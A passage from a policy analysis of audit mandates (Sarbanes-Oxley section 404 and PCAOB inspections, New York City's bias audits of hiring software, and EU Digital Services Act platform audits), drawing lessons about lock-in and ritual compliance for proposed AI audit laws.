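To give small companies more time to prepare, the SEC postponed all of section 404 for those with a public float (the value of shares held by outside investors) below $75 million. Their managers began assessing internal controls in late 2007, but the SEC kept postponing the auditor's part. In July 2010, before any of these companies had to have the audit, the Dodd-Frank Act permanently exempted them from it. The exemption covered nearly 6,000 companies, which accounted for about 6% of US equity capital.

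Investors could not always tell which companies had skipped the audit. The Government Accountability Office's *Internal Controls* (2013) recommended that the SEC consider requiring companies to disclose whether they had obtained one.

A better method of auditing internal controls arrived in 2007, but small companies avoided it anyway. People who want to postpone AI audits usually present the delay as time to develop a better method, and the earlier break-even calculation assumed that lawmakers who wait will eventually impose it. The case for waiting is weaker if they may never do so.

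### Were the audits worth their cost?

*The effect of SOX section 404* (Iliev, 2010) compared companies just above the $75 million line, which had to comply in 2004, with very similar companies just below it, which did not. Foreign companies below a separate $700 million line could delay only the auditor's report, which helped distinguish the effect of the outside audit from that of managers' own assessments.

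Iliev found that section 404 made companies report earnings more cautiously, so managers were probably exaggerating profits less. But compliance was expensive, and on balance section 404 reduced the market value of small companies. In the break-even calculation, *h* was therefore negative for these companies' owners under the first standard. Market value doesn't include benefits to others, such as lenders or investors in general, and the result may not hold for large companies, which could spread the cost over far more business.

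Later evidence seems more favorable to the audits. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, studied small companies that were exempt from having an auditor check their managers' reports on internal controls. They estimated what the exemption saved by comparing the growth of audit fees at exempt and non-exempt companies, then estimated the losses from weak controls that exempt companies had failed to disclose.

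| Estimated effect of the exemption, 2007–2014 | Total |
|---|---|
| Audit fees saved | $388 million |
| Lower operating performance because companies did not fix weak controls | $719 million |
| Fall in market value that came late because companies did not disclose weak controls | $935 million |

The two losses should not be added together and treated as waste, because a share price that stays too high for a year transfers money from people who buy during that year to people who sell. Even so, the performance loss alone is almost twice the saving in fees. This estimate is less certain than the figure for fees because it depends on identifying weak controls that companies did not report and attributing poor results to them.

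Iliev studied the first standard, while most of the period Ge and colleagues studied came after Auditing Standard No. 5 replaced it. The two studies are consistent with the new standard having turned a harmful audit into a useful one, but they cannot establish this because they used different methods and measured different things.

### Weak controls that nobody reported

When a company finds a serious error in its published accounts, it restates them. Such an error often means that a control was weak, so researchers can check whether the company had reported the weakness before correcting the accounts. Rice and Weber did this in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404?* (2012) for companies whose errors they could link to weak controls. Only a minority had reported the weakness while their accounts were wrong, and the proportion fell over time.

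A later study by Rice, Weber and a colleague covered 659 companies that restated their accounts between November 2004 and 2010, according to the American Accounting Association. Of these, 134 had already reported a material weakness, meaning a flaw in their controls serious enough to let a major error through. Of the other 525, 314 admitted to weak controls only when they restated. So of the 448 companies that reported weak controls at some point, only 30% did so before restating.

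The sample includes only companies whose accounts were wrong, so it leaves out cases where an auditor found a flaw and the company fixed it before any error occurred. The finding therefore doesn't mean that control audits miss 70% of weak controls. Hood's team saw the same drawback in Power's examples. The finding does show that a clean report was poor protection for investors in the companies where something had gone wrong.

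Incentives seem to be part of the problem. Rice and Weber found that companies were less likely to report weak controls when they needed to raise money from outside investors and so had more to lose from bad news. As in Gujarat, a better test alone would not fix this.

Companies reported fewer weak controls over time, but the falling share of early warnings also makes this trend hard to interpret. Controls may have improved, or companies and auditors may have become worse at reporting weak ones. The rewrite is one possible cause, since auditors were doing less testing, but the studies do not isolate its effect.

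### Inspecting the auditors

The PCAOB also inspects completed audits. Its inspectors choose some of a firm's audits, read the files and interview the staff. The most serious findings go into Part I.A of the inspection report. The PCAOB's *Staff Update on 2024 Inspection Activities* (2025) explains that in these cases the auditor signed an opinion on the accounts, the controls or both without enough evidence to support it.

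The Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC) audit companies that make up about 80% of the US stock market's value. *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives figures for these four and the next two largest firms. *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025* (Jha, 2026) gives the total for all inspected firms.

| Share of inspected audits with a Part I.A finding | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
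|---|---|---|---|
| Big Four | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| All inspected firms | 46% | 38% | 23% |

These figures overstate how common bad audits are, because inspectors mostly choose risky ones. At the time of the 2024 update, PCAOB staff expected serious findings in about 19% of the audits they picked at random and 37% of those they picked for risk. The figures also mix two kinds of audit, since all the inspected audits covered a company's accounts, but only 59% of those in 2024 covered its controls too.

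The control audits had recurring faults. Some auditors of smaller companies never tested whether one person could enter transactions in the ledger without anyone's approval. Others tested a control partway through the year and did not check whether it still worked at the end. When the control was a manager's review of an estimate, some auditors did not examine what the manager had done. An AI auditor could make the same mistake by accepting an executive's approval of a safety test without examining what the executive had done.

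A PCAOB inspector usually learns only whether the auditor gathered enough evidence, and in most cases cannot tell whether the accounts were wrong. The back-checks in Gujarat were different because engineers repeated the measurement. After a serious PCAOB finding, the audit firm often does more work. According to PCAOB staff, this work may confirm the original opinion, but in some cases it uncovers an error and the company restates its accounts. Investors therefore cannot use the share of audits with serious findings to work out how many companies' accounts are wrong.

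### Better audits or a gentler inspector?

The improvement in 2025 was suspiciously large. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that earlier trends would have put the Big Four's rate at 14% to 17%, rather than the actual 8%, and that a fall this large from 2024 would happen by chance alone about once in 14,000 times. EY, whose rate dropped from 28% to 5%, credited a $1 billion investment in technology and staff.

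But the inspector, the PCAOB, had changed too. In 2025, the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the board, although the Senate removed that part. The SEC then replaced all but one of the board's members and cut its budget and staff. The blog post suggests that the new board or the SEC may have removed findings that inspectors had proposed. It notes that the four firms' reports were dated up to nine weeks apart, whereas a year earlier they all had the same date. It calls this explanation speculative, because the law keeps the process secret. Jha reports that in October 2026 the board's new chairman, Demetrios Logothetis, said staff were still working out what had caused the improvement.

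Inspections of auditors are supposed to keep audits from becoming a formality. If the inspectors become lenient, their reports can create false assurance about the auditors, and outsiders have no independent measurement to detect this.

Cohn (2026) reported in *PCAOB chair plans to overhaul inspections* that Logothetis has also set out plans to change the inspection programme and a new standard on audit firms' quality control. In the autumn, the board updated its standard-setting agenda after its first public consultation on it, according to Hagy (2026) in *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period*.

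The SEC may stop requiring control audits for most of the companies that still need them. Congress tied the small-company exemption to categories that the SEC defines, so the SEC can widen the exemption by changing its definitions. *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions, Other Reforms to Boost IPOs* (Ho) describes a May 2026 proposal to keep the audit only for the largest category of companies and raise that category's threshold from $700 million to $2 billion. Georgiev (2026), a law professor who opposes the proposal in its current form, calculated that about 1,600 companies would no longer need the audit, a cut of 58%.

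Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework* cites the SEC's estimate that companies below the new threshold account for only 6.5% of the market's public float. But companies would also need five years of reporting before the audit applied. Georgiev points out that this would exempt GE Vernova, a power-equipment company with a public float of $144 billion, because it only recently separated from General Electric.

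Audit firms are resisting the SEC's rollback of audit rules. *SEC audit rule rollback puts $400m in accounting fees at risk* (Umesh, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that they stand to lose more than $400 million in fees. Lock-in theory predicts this kind of vested interest, since the people who sell an audit have a reason to defend it whether or not it works. But Congress and the SEC have repeatedly narrowed the mandate these firms are defending. Illinois has no equivalent of the PCAOB to rewrite its audit method, and a state that created one would also have to protect it from political pressure to make the audits easier.

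## New York City's bias audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to have their automated hiring software audited for bias every year. It was the first law anywhere to require independent bias audits of commercial AI systems, which makes it the nearest precedent for an AI audit mandate. The audit method was also immature. Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, who had done these audits themselves, wrote in *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) that compliance audits of AI still had no agreed procedures or standards.

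### What employers must do

The law covers software that scores, ranks or classifies candidates and that "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. An example is a program that reads applications and gives each person a score out of 100. An employer that uses such a tool for jobs in the city must:

- hire an independent auditor every year to compare the tool's results by sex and by race or ethnicity
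- publish a summary of the audit on its website
- tell candidates that it uses the tool

Fines under Local Law 144 run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, but the law doesn't stop an employer from using a tool that an audit shows to be biased. Other discrimination laws still apply. The City Council relied on publicity, expecting job seekers to avoid biased tools and employers to demand fairer ones from vendors.

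The council passed the law in late 2021 and left the details to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which also enforces it. DCWP postponed the start twice while it rewrote its rules.

### The impact ratio

Auditors report an impact ratio for each group, which is the group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool advances 30 of 60 men (50%) and 18 of 45 women (40%), the ratio for women is 0.8. American employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 requires auditors to report the ratio but sets no minimum.

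Many tools produce a score and leave the decision to the employer, so the auditor needs a substitute for the selection rate. DCWP's first draft compared the groups' average scores. Its second draft, in December 2022, compared the share of each group that scored above the median, the middle score of all applicants. DCWP (2023) adopted the final rule in April 2023, after another public hearing, and kept the comparison with the median.

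Few employers take half of their applicants forward, however. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for a job, and 50 of each score above the median:

| Applicants the employer takes forward | Men | Women | Impact ratio for women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 100 (everyone above the median) | 50 | 50 | 1.0 |
| Top 50 | 35 | 15 | 0.43 |
| Top 20 | 18 | 2 | 0.11 |

The published audit would show a perfect 1.0. If the employer interviewed only the top 20, a man would be nine times as likely as a woman to get an interview.

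Filippi, Zannone and colleagues at Holistic AI, a company that sells these audits, made this criticism in *Local Law 144* (2023) before the city adopted the final rule. They showed that comparing averages can fail in the same way, for example when two groups have the same average but one group's scores are more spread out. Suppose both groups have bell-shaped scores averaging 50, with standard deviations of 5 and 15. Both metrics give a ratio of 1.0, but if the employer requires a score of 65, about 16% of the more varied group will pass and only about 0.1% of the other.

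The problem was milder in real data. Filippi and colleagues used records of 77,460 candidates to study ten scoring models from a recruitment company that advanced every candidate who scored at least 50 out of 100. They checked each model for differences by gender and by ethnicity. In 16 of the 20 comparisons, using the median and using the company's real cut-off gave the same result about which groups fell below 0.8. In three, a ratio was below 0.8 at the real cut-off but not at the median, and in one it was below 0.8 only at the median. Agreement was fairly likely here because the company's cut-off was in the middle of the scale. An employer that interviews only the top few percent could see much larger differences between the two methods.

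The researchers proposed averaging the impact ratio over all possible cut-offs, or reporting the share of cut-offs at which the ratio is at least 0.8. They recommended that if an employer always uses the same cut-off, the ratio be calculated at that cut-off. The city could have adopted any of these methods without further research.

### Has the city changed the metric?

The city's rules, as published online by American Legal Publishing, still include the median more than three years after the criticism, although DCWP could replace it without a new law.

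The rules describe the calculations as a minimum, so auditors may add better ones, but they seem to add little. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) collected 116 audits published up to November 2024. Nearly all covered only the sex and race categories that the law requires, and few looked at age or disability, which are also common grounds for discrimination. This fits the lock-in argument that clients will pay for the audit that the law accepts and not for a better one.

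One auditor told Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing Work*, that the switch from averages to the median caused delays and extra work, even though it came before the city began enforcing the law.

New York City Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. The study could give the city a reason to revise the audits, but it comes more than four years after the council first required them.

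### A fixed formula and almost any data

DCWP prescribed the arithmetic in detail but left much of the rest to auditors. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, note that the rules let auditors decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), who sell auditing software, add in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* that a company could use data from any place and any period. Some of the published figures made them suspect that the applicants were not from New York.

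Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 auditors and other experts in the second half of 2023. Some had struggled to get data from software vendors, who were not subject to the law and worried about trade secrets. One said a dishonest auditor could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Another described a client that had no data on applicants' gender and assumed a 50/50 split because that was roughly the national average.

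The interviewees also disagreed about who counted as an auditor. Some thought an auditor could advise the client on how to fix a problem, while others thought this would destroy the auditor's independence. A few early audits came from another department of the same company. NetChoice's complaint about undefined audits fits this part of New York's experience well.

The rules let auditors use "test data" when an employer has too little real data, and Gerchick and colleagues found that about one in six published audits did so. In some cases, the auditor had generated scores for imaginary applicants with a random-number function. Random scores tend to be similar for every group, however biased the software is, so such an audit provides no information about the tool.

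Auditors who used real data often didn't know every applicant's sex or race. Some of this information was missing in 83% of the audits, and the gaps can change the result a great deal. Suppose a tool advances 50% of the men and 45 of 100 women, which gives the women a ratio of 0.9. Another 50 applicants did not state their sex. If they were all women and the tool rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 45 out of 150, or 30%, and the ratio would be 0.6. If the tool advanced them all, the ratio would be about 1.27.

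Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the audits that disclosed how much information was missing. In the worst case, 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That case is unlikely, because it puts all the missing applicants in one group. When they assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of sexes and races as the rest, the figure fell to 28%.

Small groups also cause difficulty because a single selection can change their ratio substantially. In one row of a sample table in the rules, also published by American Legal Publishing, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American or Alaska Native applicants, for a ratio of 0.789. If it had selected one more, the ratio would have been about 0.90. The rules therefore let auditors leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. This avoids misleading figures, but it also lets an audit omit the groups about which least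 is known.

An employer can follow all these rules and still learn little about whether its software discriminates, which is means-ends decoupling. Some audits could also give false assurance. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published case of that auditor failing a tool.

In 53% of the audits, though, at least one group had a ratio below 0.8. The metric was flawed, but it still produced warnings that somebody could have investigated.

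### Most employers published nothing

In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested whether a job seeker could find the audits. In October and November 2023, 155 students at Cornell University searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After checking the students' findings and asking the employers for corrections, the researchers had 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city at the time, 14 had published an audit.

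These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and others may have notified candidates only after they applied. The sample also consisted mostly of employers that hire Cornell graduates or offer many internships. The main difficulty is that each employer decides for itself whether the law applies. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human's conclusion. Two companies could therefore use identical software, and only one would need an audit.

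Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance", meaning that an outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer has broken the law. Of the 26 employers that replied to their survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Some of the people Groves and colleagues interviewed blamed lobbying by software vendors and large employers for the narrow definition. Civil society groups had asked the city to drop the words "substantially assist" because employers could use them to exempt themselves.

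Employers also had a reason to hide bad results. A published ratio below 0.8 could help a rejected applicant or a federal regulator build a discrimination case, which might cost far more than a city fine. Several auditors said clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer took down a report that showed low ratios in two demographic categories, although it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

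This may explain why nearly all the ratios that Wright and colleagues found were above 0.8. Their finding is compatible with the 53% from the later study, because a single audit can contain dozens of ratios and only one has to be low for the audit to count toward the 53%. Published audits are a poor guide to hiring software in general if employers with bad results are keeping them private.

The law had some good effects. One employer told the researchers that it had stopped using these tools for jobs in New York. Auditors said that some clients had begun to document their AI systems and discuss them with staff. Publishing the audits also let outsiders discover how weak many of them were. But nobody knows whether discrimination has fallen, so we cannot tell whether the audits have done more good than harm. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, concluded from the auditor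 interviews that the law had "resoundingly failed" to create a robust auditing system that made hiring fairer.

### One problem or seventeen?

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of how DCWP had enforced the law in its first two years. DCWP had examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 potential violations, though one company may have had several. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had published the results.

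DCWP had not used its own written procedure for these reviews or consulted the city's technology office, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). It also took the names of the 32 companies from lists, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union, of companies that had already published an audit. The review could therefore find flaws in published audits, but it could not identify companies that had failed to publish one.

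DCWP mostly waited for complaints and received few. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline, 75% of the calls never reached the department. An operator told one caller to complain to the employer that had supposedly broken the law.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It agreed to monitor whether companies renewed their audits each year and to ask for demonstrations of the software. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints, to set up a process for finding violations without complaints, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Wright and colleagues say the law gives DCWP no power to start investigations on its own. The Comptroller says the law allows such investigations but DCWP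 rarely starts them.

### Which failures support the objection?

The median metric supports the lock-in argument. The city wrote a weak measure into its rules and kept it after critics explained the problem and offered alternatives. But the mistake was avoidable under Liebowitz and Margolis's test, because a better method was already available and easy to adopt. Waiting for the science to mature would not have helped unless DCWP had also listened to the critics. A requirement to review the metric every year might have helped more than a delay.

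The confusion over data and auditors supports the ritual argument. Auditors had no settled professional practice that treated random scores as unacceptable, and the rules did not forbid them either. A more mature profession would probably have prevented the worst audits, and so would a few more rules, such as Galdon Clavell and González Sendino's proposed requirement that audits use data from the past year and from hiring in New York. They also suggest that regulators rerun a small random sample of audits in full, much like the back-checks in Gujarat.

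Employers' discretion over whether the law covers them is a separate problem from immature methods. Even if the city had started with a perfect test of bias, an employer could have decided that its software did not "substantially assist" anyone and skipped the audit. Such discretion would defeat any audit law, and it probably matters more than the choice of metric, because a metric can mislead only when somebody has done an audit.

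Weak enforcement would defeat any audit law too. DCWP found only one potential violation, while the Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found 17. The rules were clear enough for a careful reviewer to apply, so the state of the science cannot explain the difference.

The law doesn't require employers to act on a bad result, and it is harder to say whether the immaturity of audits explains this. The omission is mainly a choice about the law's design, since a city could require audits by a mature method and still let employers ignore the results. But legislators also have good reason not to ban software based on a metric they don't trust, so an immature method can lead to a weaker law. New York compromised by requiring employers to publish their results without setting a standard the results had to meet. Employers with bad results then faced legal risk if they published them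 and little risk of a fine if they didn't.

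## Platform audits under the EU Digital Services Act

Unlike New York, which fixed a metric, the European Union leaves most of the audit method to the auditors. Its Digital Services Act (DSA), adopted in October 2022, requires the largest online platforms and search engines to pay for an audit every year. If audits stop improving and become a formality mainly because lawmakers write a crude method into the rules, the DSA's audits should have done better.

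### A duty without a method

Article 37 requires audits of services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. The company chooses and pays an independent auditor, who checks whether it met each of its obligations under the Act. Some obligations are concrete, such as telling users why a post was removed. Articles 34 and 35 are much broader, requiring the company to assess "systemic risks", including illegal content, threats to elections and harm to children, and to take effective measures against them. An AI developer's safety framework poses a similar problem for an auditor, because in both cases the company writes its own account of the risks.

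The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) supplies the detailed audit rules, which the Commission can amend without a new Act. It settles the form of the audit:

- Auditors must reach "reasonable assurance", a high but not absolute level of confidence.
- For each obligation, they conclude that the company's compliance is positive, positive with comments or negative. One negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative.
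- If they cannot reach a conclusion, they must explain why.
- They report on a standard template and attach their contract with the company.

The regulation gives much less detail on how to find out whether a company complied. Auditors choose their own tests and samples, although they must justify the samples. They have to test algorithms only when they have "reasonable doubts" or think a test is necessary. They base their criteria on the benchmarks that the company uses. An auditor who finds that a company met its own benchmark, but who has reservations about that benchmark, should give a conclusion of "positive with comments".

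Some companies objected that the method was not ready. Booking.com argued that other fields generally reserve reasonable assurance for "highly quantitative" subjects, and Google warned that auditors would apply the standard inconsistently. The Commission kept the standard despite these objections.

### A forecast about the audit market

Before the first audit reports appeared, *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (Terzis, Veale and Gaumann, 2024) tried to predict who would do the audits and how. It drew on the EU rules, the UK's online safety law, companies' responses to consultations, and the services audit firms were advertising. It described three possible futures, in which the Big Four accounting firms absorb the new field, technology start-ups take it over, or non-profit groups develop methods based on published research.

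The researchers thought the rules favoured the Big Four accounting firms. Under a late addition to the regulation's preamble, auditing a company's accounts should not disqualify a firm from auditing its compliance with the DSA. They also expected a cycle they called "benchmark-as-we-go", in which a company proposes a benchmark, the auditor comments on it, and the two agree on a version that becomes fixed over the years. This would create lock-in even without a mandated method. If auditors' benchmarks differed, companies could choose an auditor with an easy one. Auditors might also use Article 37(5), which lets them leave out what they could not audit, to avoid the hardest questions.

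### The first reports

Nineteen services published their first audits in late 2024. The accounting firms EY, Deloitte and KPMG did 17 of them. FTI Consulting audited X, formerly Twitter, and Holistic AI audited Wikipedia.

Holznagel (2025), in *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits*, expected the auditors to explain what the law's vaguer words required. Instead, EY copied the text of each obligation into its report on Facebook and added Facebook's own definition where one existed. Its contract with Facebook's owner, Meta, ruled out "opinions of legal interpretation". For example, the Act requires platforms to suspend users who "frequently" post clearly illegal content, and Facebook imposed its first block, for 24 hours, after seven violations in a year. Holznagel considered this surprisingly lenient, but found no instance of EY calling any of Meta's definitions inadequate.

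Publishing the definitions was still useful because it let outsiders argue about the number seven. But an auditor who accepts the company's definition can detect only policy-practice decoupling.

The auditors were also cautious about algorithms, even though recommendation algorithms are one of the main ways a platform could spread harmful material. EY stated in its report on YouTube that it gave no "form of assurance on the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", and KPMG and Deloitte included similar statements in their reports.

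### Three versions of the same test

In *Beyond the Checkbox*, Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues (2026) examined how auditors had tested such systems. They compared how the first reports on YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, about 180 pages in all, covered three subjects: users' control over recommendations, advertising to minors, and advertising based on sensitive personal data. Two researchers read every report independently, and the team then recorded the methods, evidence, stated limits and conclusions for each platform.

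| What the auditor had to establish | YouTube (EY) | Facebook and Instagram (EY) | TikTok (KPMG) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users can change their recommendations | Compared recommendations before and after changing a setting | Checked that the setting existed and was easy to reach | Could not get enough evidence for the whole period |
| The platform can identify minors | Reported "reasonable accuracy" but gave no figures | Accepted the age that users stated | Left age checks unexamined because of a Commission investigation |
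| Advertisers do not target people by sensitive data | Checked that the menu offered no such options | Noted that advertisers' contracts made them responsible | Tested whether the system blocked banned keywords |

EY's test of Facebook was much weaker than its test of YouTube. A setting can be easy to find and still have no effect, so the Facebook check could have missed a failure that the YouTube test might have caught. Solarova and colleagues also noticed that TikTok received negative conclusions where its auditors admitted the limits of their evidence, while YouTube received positive conclusions for claims without published support. A platform could therefore look worse than its rivals because its auditor was more candid.

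The study covers only the public versions of four reports, and confidential annexes may describe better tests. However, the DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* found the same inconsistency when it compared the reports on eight platforms' rules for labelling paid posts by influencers. Every platform passed, although the auditors interpreted the obligation in different ways.

Solarova and colleagues propose adding tests with simulated users. In their example, automated accounts posing as 14- to 17-year-olds and 18- to 25-year-olds would watch videos on the same topics for up to an hour a day over 20 days. The auditors would count the advertisements matching each account's interests. This would check the platform's behaviour without relying on its documents. But the researchers admit that such audits are hard to replicate and that simulated behaviour is often unrealistic.

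Their proposed decision rule is also flawed. They would conclude that a platform was profiling minors if young accounts did not see significantly fewer matching advertisements than adult accounts. But a small test could miss a real difference by chance, and there would be no difference if the platform profiled neither group. Adding young accounts with no viewing history would give a better comparison. This alternative to the accounting firms' method is promising, but it is also immature.

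### Twenty-five items

*Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) compared how the first audits and the platforms' own first risk assessments used samples. EY applied one formula throughout its reports. If something had happened more than 250 times, the auditors examined 25 cases. Otherwise they examined 10%, with a minimum of five. If they found an exception, they tested at least 15 more, for a total of 40.

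If a platform mishandles 5% of the complaints it receives, a random sample of 25 has about a 28% chance of containing no mishandled complaint. The sample does not have to grow in proportion to the platform, so 25 complaints can be enough to reveal a common failure. But a sample that small may include no complaints in Maltese or Estonian, so it cannot show whether moderators handle those worse than complaints in English.

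KPMG took random samples and made them larger where it saw more risk. Deloitte combined statistical samples with its auditors' judgement but did not publish the models it used. Some platforms described their own sampling more fully than the auditors did. Snapchat, for instance, sampled posts at random every day to estimate how many broke its rules, and stated a margin of error of 5 percentage points.

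Sekwenz and colleagues propose that auditors draw a separate sample for each risk, such as posts from the weeks before an election, and have at least two trained people classify each item. A third group would settle disagreements. The regulation does not prevent auditors from doing this now.

### Silence where the Commission was looking

Auditors gave no conclusion in the most important cases. EY skipped 14 provisions for Facebook, and KPMG skipped six for TikTok, because the Commission was already investigating the companies' compliance with them. EY reasoned that the Commission might have contrary evidence the auditors had not seen.

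*What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (Albert, 2025) traces this practice to guidance from the European Contact Group, an industry body whose members include EY, Deloitte and KPMG. Albert suspects the firms also feared legal trouble if the Commission later contradicted them. Holznagel found no basis for the practice in Article 37. Auditors can report on the evidence they have, and a regulator's suspicion is a reason to look more closely.

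FTI ignored the guidance and was the only firm to give negative conclusions on the risk duties. It found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system, moderation and advertising affected systemic risks. X declined to follow the recommendations, citing the Commission's investigation and uncertainty about the law. The next year, X hired BDO, another member of the industry group, which gave no conclusions on the matters under investigation.

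X may have had other reasons to change firms, and the Act does not require companies to keep an auditor. Still, auditors who depend on the businesses they examine have an incentive to be lenient, as they did in Gujarat. The other audit firms could see that the harshest auditor had lost its client after one year.

### Comparing auditors with the Commission

The Commission's own findings offer a direct test of these audits. If auditors had approved the risk management of companies that the Commission later found in breach, that would be evidence of decoupling and possibly of false assurance. The available comparisons are:

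| Service | Commission's findings on illegal products or scams | First auditor's conclusion on the main risk duties |
|---|---|---|
| AliExpress | €550 million fine, July 2026 | None (KPMG) |
| Facebook and Instagram | Preliminary finding of a breach, December 2026 | None (EY) |
| Temu | €200 million fine | No audit published by December 2025 |

In each of these cases, the auditors said nothing in the first audit about the relevant duties, so they gave neither false assurance nor warning about what the Commission later condemned.

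In *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the European Commission criticised Meta's analysis of scam advertisements, including those that use AI-generated images of public figures, and noted that the risk had remained "largely unchanged" over Meta's first four yearly assessments. An auditor might have found this by comparing the assessments from one year to the next, and could have asked why the measures were not working. Meta can still contest the finding.

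Stan (2026) reports in *AliExpress fine* that the Commission penalised AliExpress for failing to stop the sale of counterfeit, unsafe and illegal goods. Temu has since had to produce an action plan. Temu must analyse the risks of its own platform and use "reliable metrics" to check whether its measures reduce them, according to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Temu to act after €200m fine under European digital law* (2026). An auditor could have asked for those metrics under Article 35.

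Comparing the audits with the Commission's findings tends to leave out the cases that would best reveal a bad audit. The Commission normally investigates before it finds a breach, and auditors who follow the industry guidance stop giving conclusions once an investigation begins. The Commission also chooses which companies to pursue, and it can examine a single risk in depth, while an auditor has to judge all the systemic risks together. The findings and the first audits cover different periods as well.

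X is the only service whose auditor reached a conclusion on the risk duties during an investigation. The Commission had not yet decided whether X met those duties in December 2025, when it fined the company €120 million for breaching transparency rules. BDO's audit, published shortly before the fine, reached no conclusion on the transparency rules.

### The second year

KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026) compared the first round of audits with 23 reports from late 2025. Across individual obligations, positive conclusions rose from 72% to 79% and negative ones fell from 11% to 6%. These percentages exclude cases in which auditors gave no conclusion, and the second round included four new services. KPMG also audits some of these platforms itself, so it has an interest in how the audit system is perceived.

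The overall opinions are not very informative. Nineteen of the 23 services received a negative opinion, but a single failure is enough to produce one. X received a negative opinion even though none of the conclusions on its individual obligations was negative. Its auditor cited the number of investigations, while EY gave Facebook and Instagram no overall opinion for the same reason.

Auditors were often critical when an obligation was concrete. The Act requires platforms to tell people promptly what happened to their reports of illegal content and how to appeal. The share of negative conclusions on this obligation rose from 15% to 43%. Auditors can check the date on a notice and whether it mentions an appeal, so a company can't easily pass by choosing its own definition of compliance.

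By contrast, only 5% of second-year conclusions on the duty to assess systemic risks were negative. Another 45% were positive with comments, 32% were positive without comments, and auditors could not reach a conclusion in the remaining 18%. In the first year, auditors often asked for a formal process with written procedures and training. By the second, most companies had one, and auditors wanted better records of how companies assessed new products.

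There is some evidence that the substance of the risk assessments improved less than the records, though better records may still lead to better decisions. EPD, a network of organisations that support democracy, and the Civil Liberties Union for Europe compared the platforms' first two published sets of risk assessments. They found "no meaningful evolution" in how companies described and addressed threats to elections and public debate. The companies still mostly blamed outsiders and seldom considered the risks created by the design of their own platforms. Both groups campaign on these issues and looked at only one kind of risk, but the pattern fits Bromley and Powell's account of means-ends decoupling.

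### Has the open method hardened?

Some parts of the audits improved. More second-year reports summarised their conclusions in a table, and auditors often tested outcomes directly when a company's internal controls were too weak to rely on. The criteria can also change without a new law. The Commission issued guidelines on protecting minors in July 2025, and KPMG expects them to become the main benchmark for that obligation. New York's fixed formula has not adapted as easily.

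But the audits also show early signs of informal lock-in. Of the 19 services in the first round, 17 kept their auditor for the second. EY's sampling formula appeared in many reports, and Solarova and colleagues found EY's methods and conclusions for Facebook and Instagram nearly identical, although the platforms and their users differ. Auditors still did not consistently disclose how they had tested each obligation. X had been the only platform whose auditor reached conclusions during investigations, but when BDO became its auditor, it followed the industry's practice of not doing so.

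Two rounds of audits are too few to show that the firms would keep these methods after a clearly better one became available. The Commission could also change all the firms' practice at once by amending the regulation to require tests with simulated users on the largest platforms, set minimum samples for each major risk, or forbid auditors to skip a provision only because it is under investigation. At the end of 2025, it had not formally addressed the skipped provisions.

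Leaving the audit method open seems mostly to have shifted the ritual in audits of the systemic-risk duties to the auditors' templates and the companies' own definitions. Audits of concrete obligations under the same open rules produced many critical findings. This difference supports the ritual argument that auditors check what they can when they lack a good test, and it counts against the idea that lawmakers can avoid the problem by not prescribing one.

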